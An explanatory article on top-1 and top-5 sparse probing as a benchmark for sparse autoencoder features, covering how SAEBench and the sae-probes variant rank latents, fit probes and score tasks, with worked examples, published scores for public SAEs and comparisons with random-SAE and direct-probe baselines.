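# Top-1 and top-5 sparse probing accuracy as a test of sparse autoencoder features

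## What is sparse probing, and why is it used to test sparse autoencoders?

Sparse probing tests how well a property of a text, such as being in French or praising a product, can be detected from a few units inside a neural network. Researchers use it to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break a language model's internal activity into thousands of units in the hope that each unit stands for one recognisable concept. The tester picks the one or five units that look most relevant to a labelled concept and fits a simple classifier on those units alone. The top-1 or top-5 accuracy is the percentage of new texts that the classifier labels correctly.

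### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. Much SAE work studies the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds its output to. In GPT-2 small, that vector has 768 numbers per token.

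A model has far more concepts to represent than it has numbers in its activations. The usual hypothesis is that it stores concepts as directions in the space of activations, using more directions than there are dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. As a result, a single unit can respond to unrelated things. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a unit in a small language model that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

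An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers $h$, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the paper behind the standard suite of SAE evaluations, give the basic form:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent, and each latent owns one column of $W_D$, which is a direction in activation space. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is therefore a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, plus a fixed offset $b_D$. The number of latents in the dictionary is the SAE's width. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

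$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' values, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. This penalty is a stand-in for L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token, which developers want to keep low.

In a toy example, the activation has only two numbers, $x = (3, 4.5)$, and the SAE has four latents and $b_D = 0$. For simplicity, the encoder measures how far $x$ extends along each latent's decoder direction, then adds a bias.

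| Latent | Direction | Extent of $x$ along it | Bias | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4.5 | −4.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.4 | −0.4 | 5.0 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Two latents fire, so the count for this token is 2 (L0 is the average of such counts over many tokens). The decoder returns 0.4 × (0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4.4), which differs from the original by 0.1 in one coordinate, for a squared error of 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.54 and the loss is 0.55. Turning latent 2 off would lower the penalty to 0.5 but raise the error to 0.25, for a loss of 0.75, so training would keep it on. A larger $\lambda$ favors a sparser but less exact description. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 5.41 with both latents and 5.25 with latent 3 alone, so training would turn latent 2 off.

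Real SAEs are much larger. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs at widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, with L0 anywhere from 20 to 1,000; most earlier work stayed between 20 and 200. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. They also dropped the penalty altogether in favour of a rule called TopK, which keeps the K largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, so that the developer sets L0 directly. (That K has nothing to do with the k of sparse probing, which counts the latents a classifier may read.)

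### The missing answer key

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers can't grade an SAE by comparing its dictionary with one. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so researchers rely on proxies. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) announced the beta version of *SAEBench*, they wrote that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

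For years, developers mostly judged a new SAE design by how accurately it reconstructed activations at a given L0, because they could compute the loss. But the loss doesn't measure whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE of unlimited width assigns a separate latent to every possible activation. Exactly one latent fires each time and the reconstruction is perfect, so no SAE could score better. Yet each latent would indicate only that one particular activation had occurred, and a researcher who studied the dictionary would learn nothing about how the model organises information.

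No one can build that SAE, but milder versions of the problem occur in SAEs of ordinary size. Suppose one latent fires on tokens that start with S and another fires on the token "short". Every "short" starts with S, so having both fire is redundant. The SAE can lower its loss by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the first latent silent on that word, since fewer latents then fire and the reconstruction is no worse. Karvonen and colleagues call the first latent gerrymandered, meaning that it looks like a detector for initial S but fails on an arbitrary handful of S-words.

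Researchers have several partial ways to test an SAE without knowing which features it should find. Some use settings where they do know the answer, such as models that play board games or artificial activations built from a known dictionary, but the results may not carry over to language. Others have a language model write a description of each latent and check whether the description predicts when the latent fires. This can show that a latent is describable, but not whether the SAE has found a particular concept that a researcher cares about.

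Sparse probing checks for only a small set of the features a model might have. Gao and colleagues reason that a good SAE should contain certain features, such as sentiment and the language of a text, and that one can check whether they are there. They acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a model to have. It also leaves most of the dictionary unexamined, because a few dozen labelled concepts involve only a small fraction of 65,000 latents.

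### Probes, and what happens when they may read only k units

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a labelled property of a text from a model's internal numbers. Usually it is a logistic regression, which computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

where $z$ holds the numbers the probe reads, $w$ holds one learned weight for each, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ squashes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. To probe for French, a researcher collects texts with the labels "French" and "not French", runs them through the model, fits $w$ and $b$ on some of the texts and scores the probe on the others. Success means that the information is present in a form a linear formula can extract. Whether the model itself makes any use of it is a separate matter, on which probing gives little evidence.

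An ordinary probe reads the whole activation vector, so it can assemble a concept that the model never represented as a unit. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A probe that adds the two will seem to reveal a "red triangle" feature. In the extreme case, one could use all of GPT-3 as the probe, feed it raw tokens, and "find" any property. Simpler probes have the same problem to a lesser degree. A full-width probe also reveals little about where in the vector the information is.

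Restricting the probe addresses both complaints. A k-sparse probe may give nonzero weight to at most k units. There are usually too many possible sets of units to try them all (65,536 latents contain about 10²² sets of five), so testers generally rank the units by a quick measure of relevance, such as how much a unit's average value differs between positive and negative texts, and keep the top k. At k = 1, the probe only learns a cutoff for a single unit's value, so if it classifies well, its accuracy must come almost entirely from the unit rather than from the probe's training.

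Sparse probing tests whether an SAE has isolated a concept in one or a few latents. The SAE is trained on activations without labels for concepts such as French, professions or angry reviews. If it has still isolated one of these concepts, a single latent should be enough to detect it. If it has spread the concept over hundreds of latents, the best single latent will do poorly, even if a probe using all of them could do well. Karvonen and colleagues treat k = 1 as ideal for people interpreting the SAE, who would like each concept to correspond to one latent, but allow slightly larger k because some concepts may naturally occupy several.

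A low score can mean that the SAE failed, but it can also mean that the language model never represented the concept clearly, which Karvonen and colleagues suspect is true of professions and demographics in small models. The model may also use different categories, and Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that its categories will match the ones people find convenient. This is much less of a problem when comparing two SAEs on the same tasks and the same model, since a concept that the model lacks is missing for both. Karvonen and colleagues intended most of their metrics for this kind of comparison, and they advise caution about comparing scores across models.

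### From neurons to latents

Sparse probing predates its use on SAEs. Researchers had been ranking and probing individual neurons for some years before Gurnee and colleagues studied the method systematically in 2023. They probed for more than 100 properties, from the grammatical role of a word to the programming language of a file, in seven of EleutherAI's open Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They varied k, the number of neurons a probe could use, from 256 down to 1 and measured how performance changed. Their aim was to learn about the language models themselves, specifically where they represent a concept and in how few neurons.

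*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* probes neurons in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that transform each token's vector separately, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron on its own. This gives training some incentive to align concepts with single neurons. The residual stream has no such step. One could rotate all of its coordinates, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same model, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. Most SAEs take the residual stream as input and translate it into latents, each of which passes through its own nonlinearity and is trained to fire rarely. This makes the latents well suited to being probed individually.

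In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues suggested using sparse probing to validate techniques for taking features out of superposition, and hoped for a large library of labelled datasets to do it with. A year later, Gao and colleagues did roughly that with 61 yes-or-no tasks. They fixed k at 1 and skipped the ranking step, fitting a separate one-number probe to every latent in the dictionary. For each task they recorded the best result, measured by the probe's prediction loss rather than its accuracy. The 2023 work had used the concepts to explore a model, but Gao and colleagues used them to evaluate the SAE, assuming that the model already represented them.

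*SAEBench* made sparse probing a shared benchmark for SAEs. The beta came out in December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025, with sparse probing as one of eight evaluations. Karvonen and colleagues went back to ranking latents by the difference in their averages, one of the simpler methods in the 2023 study. They reported plain accuracy at k = 1, 2 and 5, focusing mainly on k = 1, over 35 tasks drawn from five datasets. Anyone with a new SAE could now run the same tasks with the same settings and compare its score with those of more than 200 others. The test was also quick, because it needs only the SAE and a stored set of activations. For an SAE with 16,000 latents, it took about three minutes on a single consumer graphics card, after 15 minutes of preparation that later runs could reuse.

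The suite later gained a second version of the test, sae-probes, which builds on work by Kantamneni and colleagues. According to Chanin, the main differences are that sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of five and fits the probe more carefully, penalizing large weights and choosing the strength of the penalty by cross-validation (testing different settings on held-back parts of the training data). Both versions are called sparse probing, but their scores are not interchangeable.

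## How is the test run, step by step?

SAEBench's sparse probing test takes an SAE, its language model and a fixed collection of labelled texts, and returns one average accuracy for each k. Karvonen and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix. A result file on Hugging Face lists the exact settings and every individual score from one run in April 2025. The SAE in that run has 32,768 latents and takes its input from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

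### The tasks

Each task is to decide whether a text belongs to one particular class in a small group, which machine learning researchers call one-versus-all classification. The Europarl texts, for example, come from European Parliament proceedings in English, French, German, Spanish and Dutch. They give five tasks, one per language. The French task is to distinguish French texts from texts in the other four languages.

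The negative texts come from the same group as the positive ones, which makes some tasks harder. In the Python task, the negatives are files in C, HTML, Java and PHP, so a latent that fires on all code does not help the probe identify Python.

| Dataset | What the probe must tell apart | Entries in the configuration | Distinct tasks | Share of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Professions, from short biographies | 3 | 15 | 37.5% |
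| Amazon Reviews (category) | Kinds of product | 1 | 5 | 12.5% |
| Amazon Reviews (sentiment) | One-star and five-star reviews | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| GitHub code | Programming languages | 1 | 5 | 12.5% |
| AG News | Subjects of news articles | 1 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Europarl | Human languages | 1 | 5 | 12.5% |

The benchmark has five datasets but eight entries in its configuration, because it divides Bias in Bios into three groups of five professions and uses Amazon Reviews twice, once for product category and once for sentiment. Karvonen and colleagues count five datasets, while Chanin gives five in one place and eight in another.

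The number of tasks is similarly ambiguous. The result file contains 36 sets of scores, but two of them are for the same sentiment task with the labels swapped. One treats one-star reviews as the positives, and the other treats five-star reviews as the positives. Counting this task once gives the 35 tasks that Karvonen and colleagues report.

For each task, the benchmark samples 4,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing. A random seed determines which texts are drawn, so changing the seed would change the score slightly. Karvonen and colleagues limit each group to five classes so that positives make up at least a fifth of it. The code appears to balance positives and negatives before fitting the probes. If four-fifths of the texts were negative, a probe could score 80% by always predicting "negative", yet many of the scores on Hugging Face are between 55% and 70%.

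The benchmark keeps only the first 128 tokens of every text, or roughly 100 words of English, so that tasks need similar amounts of computation. The limit was a particular problem for the GitHub files, which often open with a licence notice that would fill much of that space. Karvonen and colleagues skip the first 150 characters of each GitHub file, about 50 tokens, which they call a "crude attempt" to avoid the notices.

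### From a text to one value per latent

The language model processes each text, and the SAE's encoder converts the activation at every token into latent values. The test doesn't use the decoder, because the probe doesn't take the reconstructed activation as input.

The benchmark discards the latents' values at special tokens, which mark the beginning or end of a text or pad short texts to a standard length. Some SAEs, including those in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, were trained without these tokens, so their latents' values there may be meaningless.

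A text of 100 tokens now has 100 values for each latent, and the probe needs one. SAEBench takes the average, a step called mean pooling:

$$\bar h_i(t) = \frac{1}{|T_t|}\sum_{j \in T_t} h_i(x_{t,j})$$

Here $T_t$ is the set of ordinary tokens in text $t$, $x_{t,j}$ is the activation at token $j$, and $h_i$ is the value of latent $i$. If a latent takes the values 0, 0, 6, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0 on an eight-token text, its pooled value is the average, 1. Karvonen and colleagues also tried keeping the largest value, but chose the average because it gave slightly higher accuracy. Averaging favours properties that appear throughout a text, such as its language, over ones that a single word reveals.

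Pooled values are much less sparse than the values at any one token. An SAE with 40 latents firing per token could have up to 5,120 nonzero averages on a 128-token text, if every token activated a different 40. The test is still strict because the probe can use only one or five of these averages.

### Choosing the latents

SAEBench ranks latents by how much their pooled values differ between the two classes in the training texts:

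$$\Delta_i = \left|\,\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{t:\,y_t=1}\bar h_i(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{t:\,y_t=0}\bar h_i(t)\,\right|$$

The label $y_t$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. The probe's inputs are the k latents with the largest $\Delta_i$, so the top five always include the top one.

Karvonen and colleagues describe this rule only in words and don't specify whether a latent that fires more on the negatives can qualify. The sentiment scores suggest that it can, so the formula above takes the absolute value. On Hugging Face, the scores for one-star and five-star reviews are identical, at 75.3%, 81.6% and 90.0% for k = 1, 2 and 5. If the rule ignored latents that fire more on the negatives, it would pick different latents for one-star and five-star reviews, and the resulting probes would almost certainly differ in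 accuracy.

The rule takes little compute because it needs only two averages per latent. Karvonen and colleagues chose it because Gurnee and colleagues had found it performed about as well as more complex methods. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on neurons, though, and latents may differ from neurons in ways that affect the ranking.

### Fitting, scoring and averaging

The benchmark next fits a logistic regression probe to the pooled values of the k chosen latents. The probe has two parameters at k = 1, a weight and an offset, and six at k = 5, five weights and an offset. Its prediction is "yes" when the predicted probability is above one half, and its score is the percentage of the 1,000 test texts it classifies correctly.

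Adding a latent usually raises the score, but it can also lower it. On one AG News subject, accuracy falls from 82.9% at k = 1 to 75.5% at k = 2, then rises to 85.3% at k = 5. Drops like this are possible because logistic regression minimises prediction loss on the training texts, and a lower training loss can still mean more mistakes on the test texts.

Finally, the benchmark averages the results within each of the eight configuration entries, then averages those eight means. The scores on Hugging Face match this calculation exactly, since the eight top-1 entries average to the reported 70.97% and the eight top-5 entries to the reported 87.08%.

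This gives the tasks very unequal weights. Sentiment has its own entry, so that one task makes up an eighth of the final score, five times as much as French or Python. Professions account for three-eighths. A plain average over the 35 tasks would have given this SAE 70.2% at k = 1 and 86.7% at k = 5. These differ from the final scores by less than one percentage point, but the difference could be larger for an SAE that is unusually good or bad at sentiment.

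### How the ranking rule can miss the best latent

Suppose an SAE has two latents that respond to positive reviews, with these pooled values on eight texts:

| Latent | Positive texts | Negative texts | Mean on positives | Mean on negatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 0, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 6 | 0.25 | 5.75 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule picks A. Any cutoff between 1 and 7 gets seven of the eight texts right, since A reads 0 on the third positive text and looks there just like a latent facing a negative review. The top-1 accuracy is 7/8, or 87.5%. B would have been perfect, but it never gets a turn, because its values are small. At k = 2 the probe has both latents and can lean on B, so accuracy rises to 8/8. (A real run would use separate texts for training and testing.)

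A low top-1 score can therefore also mean that the SAE has a good latent for the concept but the rule didn't select it. Something like this may have happened with French, where the top-1 probe gets 58.5% on Hugging Face and the top-2 probe gets 99.0%. The first latent is close to useless, so the second probably accounts for most of the top-2 probe's accuracy and might have scored nearly as well alone.

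Preferring large values makes some sense because SAE developers usually fix all the decoder directions at the same length, so a latent's value measures how much it contributes to the rebuilt activation. A contributes more than B but is a less reliable detector. Dividing each difference by the spread of the latent's values would have favoured B, because B's values don't vary at all within a class.

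### Trying every latent

Gao and colleagues' search through every latent avoids the ranking problem. The loss they minimise is cross-entropy, the standard one for a classifier:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\log\sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w z_i + b)\big)\Big]$$

The outer minimum runs over the latents $i$, and the inner ones over the weight and offset of each probe. In the example, the best probe on A has a loss of about 0.34. The loss for B can get arbitrarily close to zero, because a larger weight moves a perfect classifier's probabilities closer to the correct labels, so this method would choose B. For comparison, a probe that gives every text a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

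The search takes a lot of computation, since an SAE with 65,536 latents would need about 2.3 million separate fits to cover SAEBench's 35 tasks. Trying so many latents also makes it more likely that one fits the training texts by luck, so it is more important to score the selected latent on new texts.

The probes also take different inputs. In the formula, $z_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, the encoder's output before ReLU or TopK sets most values to zero. Suppose A had a pre-activation of 2 on the third positive text and −3 on most of the negatives, but TopK zeroed it on the positive text because other latents were larger. SAEBench's probe would receive 0 in both cases, while a probe on the pre-activation could still tell them apart. Gao and colleagues' version can therefore credit a latent with information that the SAE discards before decoding.

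Accuracy measures only whether each text is classified correctly, while cross-entropy also depends on the probe's confidence. Two latents with the same accuracy can therefore have different losses if one separates the classes by a wider margin. Lower loss is better, but an average loss can't be converted into a top-1 accuracy.

### Choosing latents by their weights in a larger probe

Another way to choose the k latents is to use the weights of an initial probe. In *A is for absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first fit a logistic regression on all the latents with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' sizes and pushes most weights to zero. They then train the final probe on the k latents with the largest remaining weights.

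Ranking by difference in means scores each latent separately, so two latents that fire on exactly the same texts can both rank highly, even though the second adds nothing to the first. An L1 probe is fitted to all the latents together and tends to give weight to only one of the two. The choice of method should affect top-5 accuracy more than top-1.

The choice also depends on the strength of the penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If $\lambda$ is very large, every weight is zero. From there, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, adding a small weight to latent $i$ lowers the average loss by $\Delta_i/4$ per unit of weight, so the latent gets a nonzero weight only when $\lambda$ falls below $\Delta_i/4$. In the example, A is the first to get one, at $\lambda$ = 5.75/4, or about 1.44. The first latent an L1 probe uses is always the one that SAEBench's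 rule would choose. But as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the probe shifts nearly all its weight to B, because no weight on A can separate the third positive text from the negatives.

SAEBench also uses sparse probing in another test, which adapts this work to measure how often one latent activates in place of another on some inputs. Karvonen and colleagues use sparse probing there to find the latents responsible for each initial letter. They start with the best single latent and keep adding the next one as long as it raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of positives that a classifier finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct.) The number of latents therefore varies by letter, whereas the main test fixes k in advance.

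### The sae-probes version

The second sparse probing test in SAEBench comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The study originally had a different aim, to find out whether SAEs could help someone build a better classifier. It collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, some deliberately difficult. The tasks include predicting whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball.

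Each of these 113 datasets supplies one task, while the default version's five datasets supply 35 between them, so the newer version has a little over three times as many tasks. Chanin compares the number of datasets, which makes the gap look larger, though the newer version does cover a much wider range of subjects.

Kantamneni and colleagues read each latent's value at the last token of the text instead of averaging over all tokens. In an ordinary language model, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. They also keep only the last 1,024 tokens of longer texts, whereas the default version keeps the beginning.

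The last token suits a short prompt such as "Jimmy Butler", because the name is complete there, but it is a more demanding test for a long review. A latent that fires on "great" in the first sentence has a pooled value above zero, but its value at the final full stop is usually 0. The SAE can score well at that position only if the model still represents the review's overall sentiment there and the SAE has a latent for it.

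Kantamneni and colleagues select latents by the absolute difference in class means, as in the default version, but use last-token values. They add an L1 penalty when they fit the probe to the k chosen latents, and choose the best of ten penalty strengths by cross-validation. They train on up to 1,024 examples, about a quarter of SAEBench's number, and test on an average of 1,945.

The penalty does little at k = 1. Shrinking the probe's only weight may move the cutoff, but it doesn't change the order of the texts unless the weight reaches zero. With more latents, the penalty can remove some of them, so a probe given 16 latents could end up using nine. Removing latents guards against fitting noise. Chanin credits the cross-validation with making the scores less sensitive to how the tester sets up the probe.

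Kantamneni and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive text above a random negative one. The example has 16 pairs of one positive and one negative text. On latent A, the positive text ranks higher in 12 pairs, ties in three and ranks lower in one. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 13.5/16, or 0.84, compared with an accuracy of 0.875. AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so a probe that ranks texts well can still score well with a badly placed cutoff.

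*SAE Probes Benchmark*, the documentation for SAEBench's package on PyPI (the public index of Python software), describes the package as the study's own code, reformatted to work with other SAEs. The recommended run uses the L1 penalty and the study's "normal" setting, rather than its settings for scarce or unbalanced data, and the example uses k = 1 and k = 16. The package keeps the cross-validation and, according to Chanin, reports accuracy and F1 as well as AUC. The documentation doesn't specify which token the probe reads or how the package ranks latents. Since the code comes from the study, it most likely still reads the last token and ranks latents by the absolute difference in means.

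The extra tasks add little time. According to *SAE Bench*, the PyPI documentation for the whole suite, sae-probes takes two minutes longer to run than the default version for an SAE with 16,000 latents, and ten minutes longer to prepare.

| | SAEBench default | sae-probes | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35 | 113 | 61 |
| What the probe reads | Latent's average over the text | Latent's value at the last token (in the original study) | Latent's pre-activation |
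| How it picks latents | Largest difference in class means | Largest difference in class means (in the original study) | Fits a probe to each and keeps the best |
| Final probe | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with a cross-validated L1 penalty | Logistic regression on one latent |
| k | 1, 2 and 5 | Set by the user | 1 |
| Score | Accuracy | AUC, F1 and accuracy | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |

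The two SAEBench versions score the same SAE differently, even when both report accuracy. Chanin ran each version five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The SAE averaged 72.2% at k = 1 and 85.2% at k = 5 with the default version, and 76.3% and 80.0% with sae-probes. The four extra latents therefore added 13 points with the default version but less than four with sae-probes. The gain was also smaller with sae-probes on the three other SAEs that Chanin tested, which included one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B. The two versions differ in their tasks, probes and probably the tokens they use, so we can't tell from these results which difference is responsible.

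## What does a top-1 or top-5 score mean, and what should it be compared with?

A top-1 accuracy of 75.6% means that a probe reading one latent per task correctly labelled an average of 75.6% of new texts across the tasks. Top-5 accuracy is measured the same way, but the probe reads five latents together. It adds up their weighted values to give one answer per text, so the score is not the average or the best of five single-latent scores.

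In sparse probing, "top-5" means that the probe can use five latents to make a single prediction. In image classification, it means that an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. That score would be uninformative in sparse probing, where tasks have only two labels and two guesses would always include the right one.

### What the accuracy of one latent shows

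When a task has equally many positive and negative texts, accuracy depends on two rates:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h - f)$$

Here $h$ is the share of positive texts that the probe labels "yes", and $f$ is the share of negative texts that it labels "yes". An accuracy of 75.6% requires $h$ to exceed $f$ by 51.2 percentage points. A latent that picks out 51.2% of the positives and no negatives would get this score, and so would one that picks out every positive and 48.8% of the negatives. The difference matters for working out what the latent represents, because the first is a reliable sign of the concept but often doesn't fire when the concept is present, while the second responds to something much broader.

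Top-1 accuracy is meant to show whether a concept has its own latent. A high score is good evidence that it does but doesn't prove it, because the probe only has to separate the positives from the negatives in the task. For example, a latent for courtroom vocabulary could pick out the attorneys from a group of five professions without being a latent for attorneys.

The gain from top-1 to top-5 roughly indicates how far the SAE has spread a concept over several latents. If one latent captures the concept, the next four add little. But the gain also depends on the rule used to rank the latents. The jump from 58.5% to 99.0% on the French task, for example, probably came from a poorly chosen first latent. Conversely, if the top five latents all fire on the same texts, the gain will be small even when lower-ranked latents hold the rest of the concept. Extra latents can also raise accuracy by detecting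 features that only correlate with the label, such as hospital vocabulary in a biography of a nurse.

### Scores of four public SAEs

Chanin ran both versions of the test five times on each of four public SAEs. The table gives the average accuracies in percent.

| SAE | Model and layer | SAEBench, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16k latents | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 75.6 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 80.6 |
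| Gemma Scope, 65k latents | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 85.2 | 76.3 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-2 small, 32k latents | GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 70.0 | 77.6 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 72.4 |
| Llama Scope, 32k latents | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 78.2 | 82.5 | 86.9 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 78.5 |

On SAEBench's default tasks, a probe on the smaller Gemma Scope SAE misclassifies 24.4% of texts with one latent and 12.9% with five, so the four extra latents remove nearly half of the errors. Across the four SAEs, the second latent adds 4.3 to 7.6 percentage points of accuracy. The third, fourth and fifth together add 4.4 to 7.9 points, or at most 2.6 points each on average. With sae-probes, going from one latent to five removes less than a fifth of the smaller Gemma Scope SAE's errors.

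For that SAE, the two top-1 scores are 75.6% and 76.3%. The best achievable score may be quite different for the two sets of tasks, so these similar scores don't show that the SAE does about equally well on both. The sae-probes tasks include predicting whether a headline made the front page, which may be hard for any probe, even one that uses the whole activation. An accuracy of 76% could be close to the limit on a task like that, but it would be poor for telling French from German.

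Scores can't be converted between the two versions by a fixed rule either. At k = 1, the Llama SAE scores 2.6 points higher than the smaller Gemma SAE on SAEBench's tasks but 2.1 points lower on sae-probes. Even within one column, comparing these two SAEs partly means comparing their language models.

### What guessing would score

The simplest baseline is a classifier that ignores the text and always predicts the more common label. If a fraction $p$ of the texts is positive, its accuracy is $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is 50% when the classes are the same size.

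SAEBench's default tasks appear to be balanced, so 50% is a reasonable baseline for guessing, which puts an accuracy of 75.6% about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

The accuracy that guessing would give on sae-probes is less certain. A logistic regression probe can set its weights to zero and always guess the more common class, so it should rarely do much worse than that. The GPT-2 SAE's average of 69.0% therefore shows only that the more common class makes up at most about 69% of the texts in an average task. Class imbalance could account for part of a sae-probes accuracy. AUC avoids this problem because a probe with no information has an expected AUC of 0.5 whatever the class balance.

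### Probing the language model directly

An SAE's score should be compared with that of a probe on the language model's own activations, because that probe might also beat a coin flip and do as well as the one using the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues gave a probe K channels (individual coordinates) of the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It scored 65%, and they report that all their SAEs did significantly better. They don't state K for this figure, although most of their sparse probing analysis uses k = 1.

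Individual channels are a fairly weak baseline, because a concept's direction usually spans many of them. There are also fewer channels to choose from. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 per token, while an SAE with 65,536 latents gives the ranking rule 28 times as many candidates. Having more candidates would probably give the SAE some advantage even if its latents were arbitrary.

Principal components might be a harder baseline to beat than raw channels because they are derived from the data. They are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. However, Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied, and for 78% in Gemma-2-2B. They attribute this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates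 at certain tokens and can be mostly independent of the input. SAEBench's ranking rule compares unscaled averages, so it could choose this component because of its size even when it predicts the label poorly. A fair test would need to rescale the components first or remove the dominant one.

A probe on the full activation vector serves as a ceiling, because it measures how much information about the label a linear formula can extract from the layer. A latent's score of 80% is very good if the full probe gets 82%, but poor if the full probe gets 99%.

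An SAE can occasionally exceed this ceiling, because it applies a nonlinear function to each token before the benchmark averages over the text. Suppose one text has two tokens with values of +1 and −1 along some direction, and another has two tokens with values of 0. Both average to 0, so a linear probe on the averaged activations can't separate them along that direction. A latent that fires only on positive values would average 0.5 on the first text and 0 on the second.

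A high ceiling may not depend on anything the language model learned in training. Even a model with random weights gives each token its own vector and carries it along the residual stream. The average of these vectors over a text roughly indicates which words the text contains, and that may be enough to identify its language or guess the subject of a news story. A latent that scores high on such a task could therefore be detecting vocabulary that would be just as detectable in an untrained network.

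### Random SAEs

A useful control keeps the trained language model but replaces the SAE with one that has random weights. Chanin built a random SAE with the same width as the 16k Gemma Scope SAE and set a single firing threshold for all its latents so that about 124.5 of them fired per token, close to the trained SAE's L0 of 124.7. Chanin also tested a copy of the trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled, so that each latent fires as before but contributes the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

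The table gives results in percent, averaged over three runs. RAVEL tests whether changing an SAE's latents can alter one fact the model recalls, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | SAEBench, k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 85.8 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Trained, with shuffled decoder | 85.7 | 88.1 | 29.0 |
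| Random, with the same L0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 29.1 |

To save computation, Chanin used only three of SAEBench's eight dataset entries: one group of five professions, review sentiment, and news subjects. The scores can therefore be compared with each other but not with those of the four public SAEs above. The trained SAE also scores higher on sae-probes than before, at 88.1% instead of 80.6%, and Chanin doesn't explain why.

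If guessing scores 50%, the random SAE scores 24.4 points above chance on SAEBench's tasks, about two-thirds of the trained SAE's 35.8. Chanin counts this as a pass for the benchmark because the random SAE is clearly worse, but warns that someone could mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful one. On these tasks, a top-5 score of 75% is about what random directions achieve, even though it is well above 50%.

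A rough calculation shows how they could do so well. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02 (parallel directions have a similarity of 1). But among 16,384 random directions, the closest to any given concept's direction has a similarity of about 0.08. If the positive and negative texts differ by two standard deviations per token along the concept's direction, and the activations vary equally in all directions, then the texts differ by 0.16 standard deviations per token along the closest random direction.

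A difference of 0.16 standard deviations is far too small to classify a single token, but the probe uses an average over the text's tokens. If a text had 100 independent tokens, averaging would cut the noise by a factor of ten, and the difference would become 1.6 standard deviations. A cutoff halfway between the two classes would then be right about 79% of the time. The exact figure means little, because the tokens of a real text aren't independent and the calculation ignores the firing threshold. Still, choosing from many latents and averaging over many tokens can make a faint accidental resemblance useful for classification.

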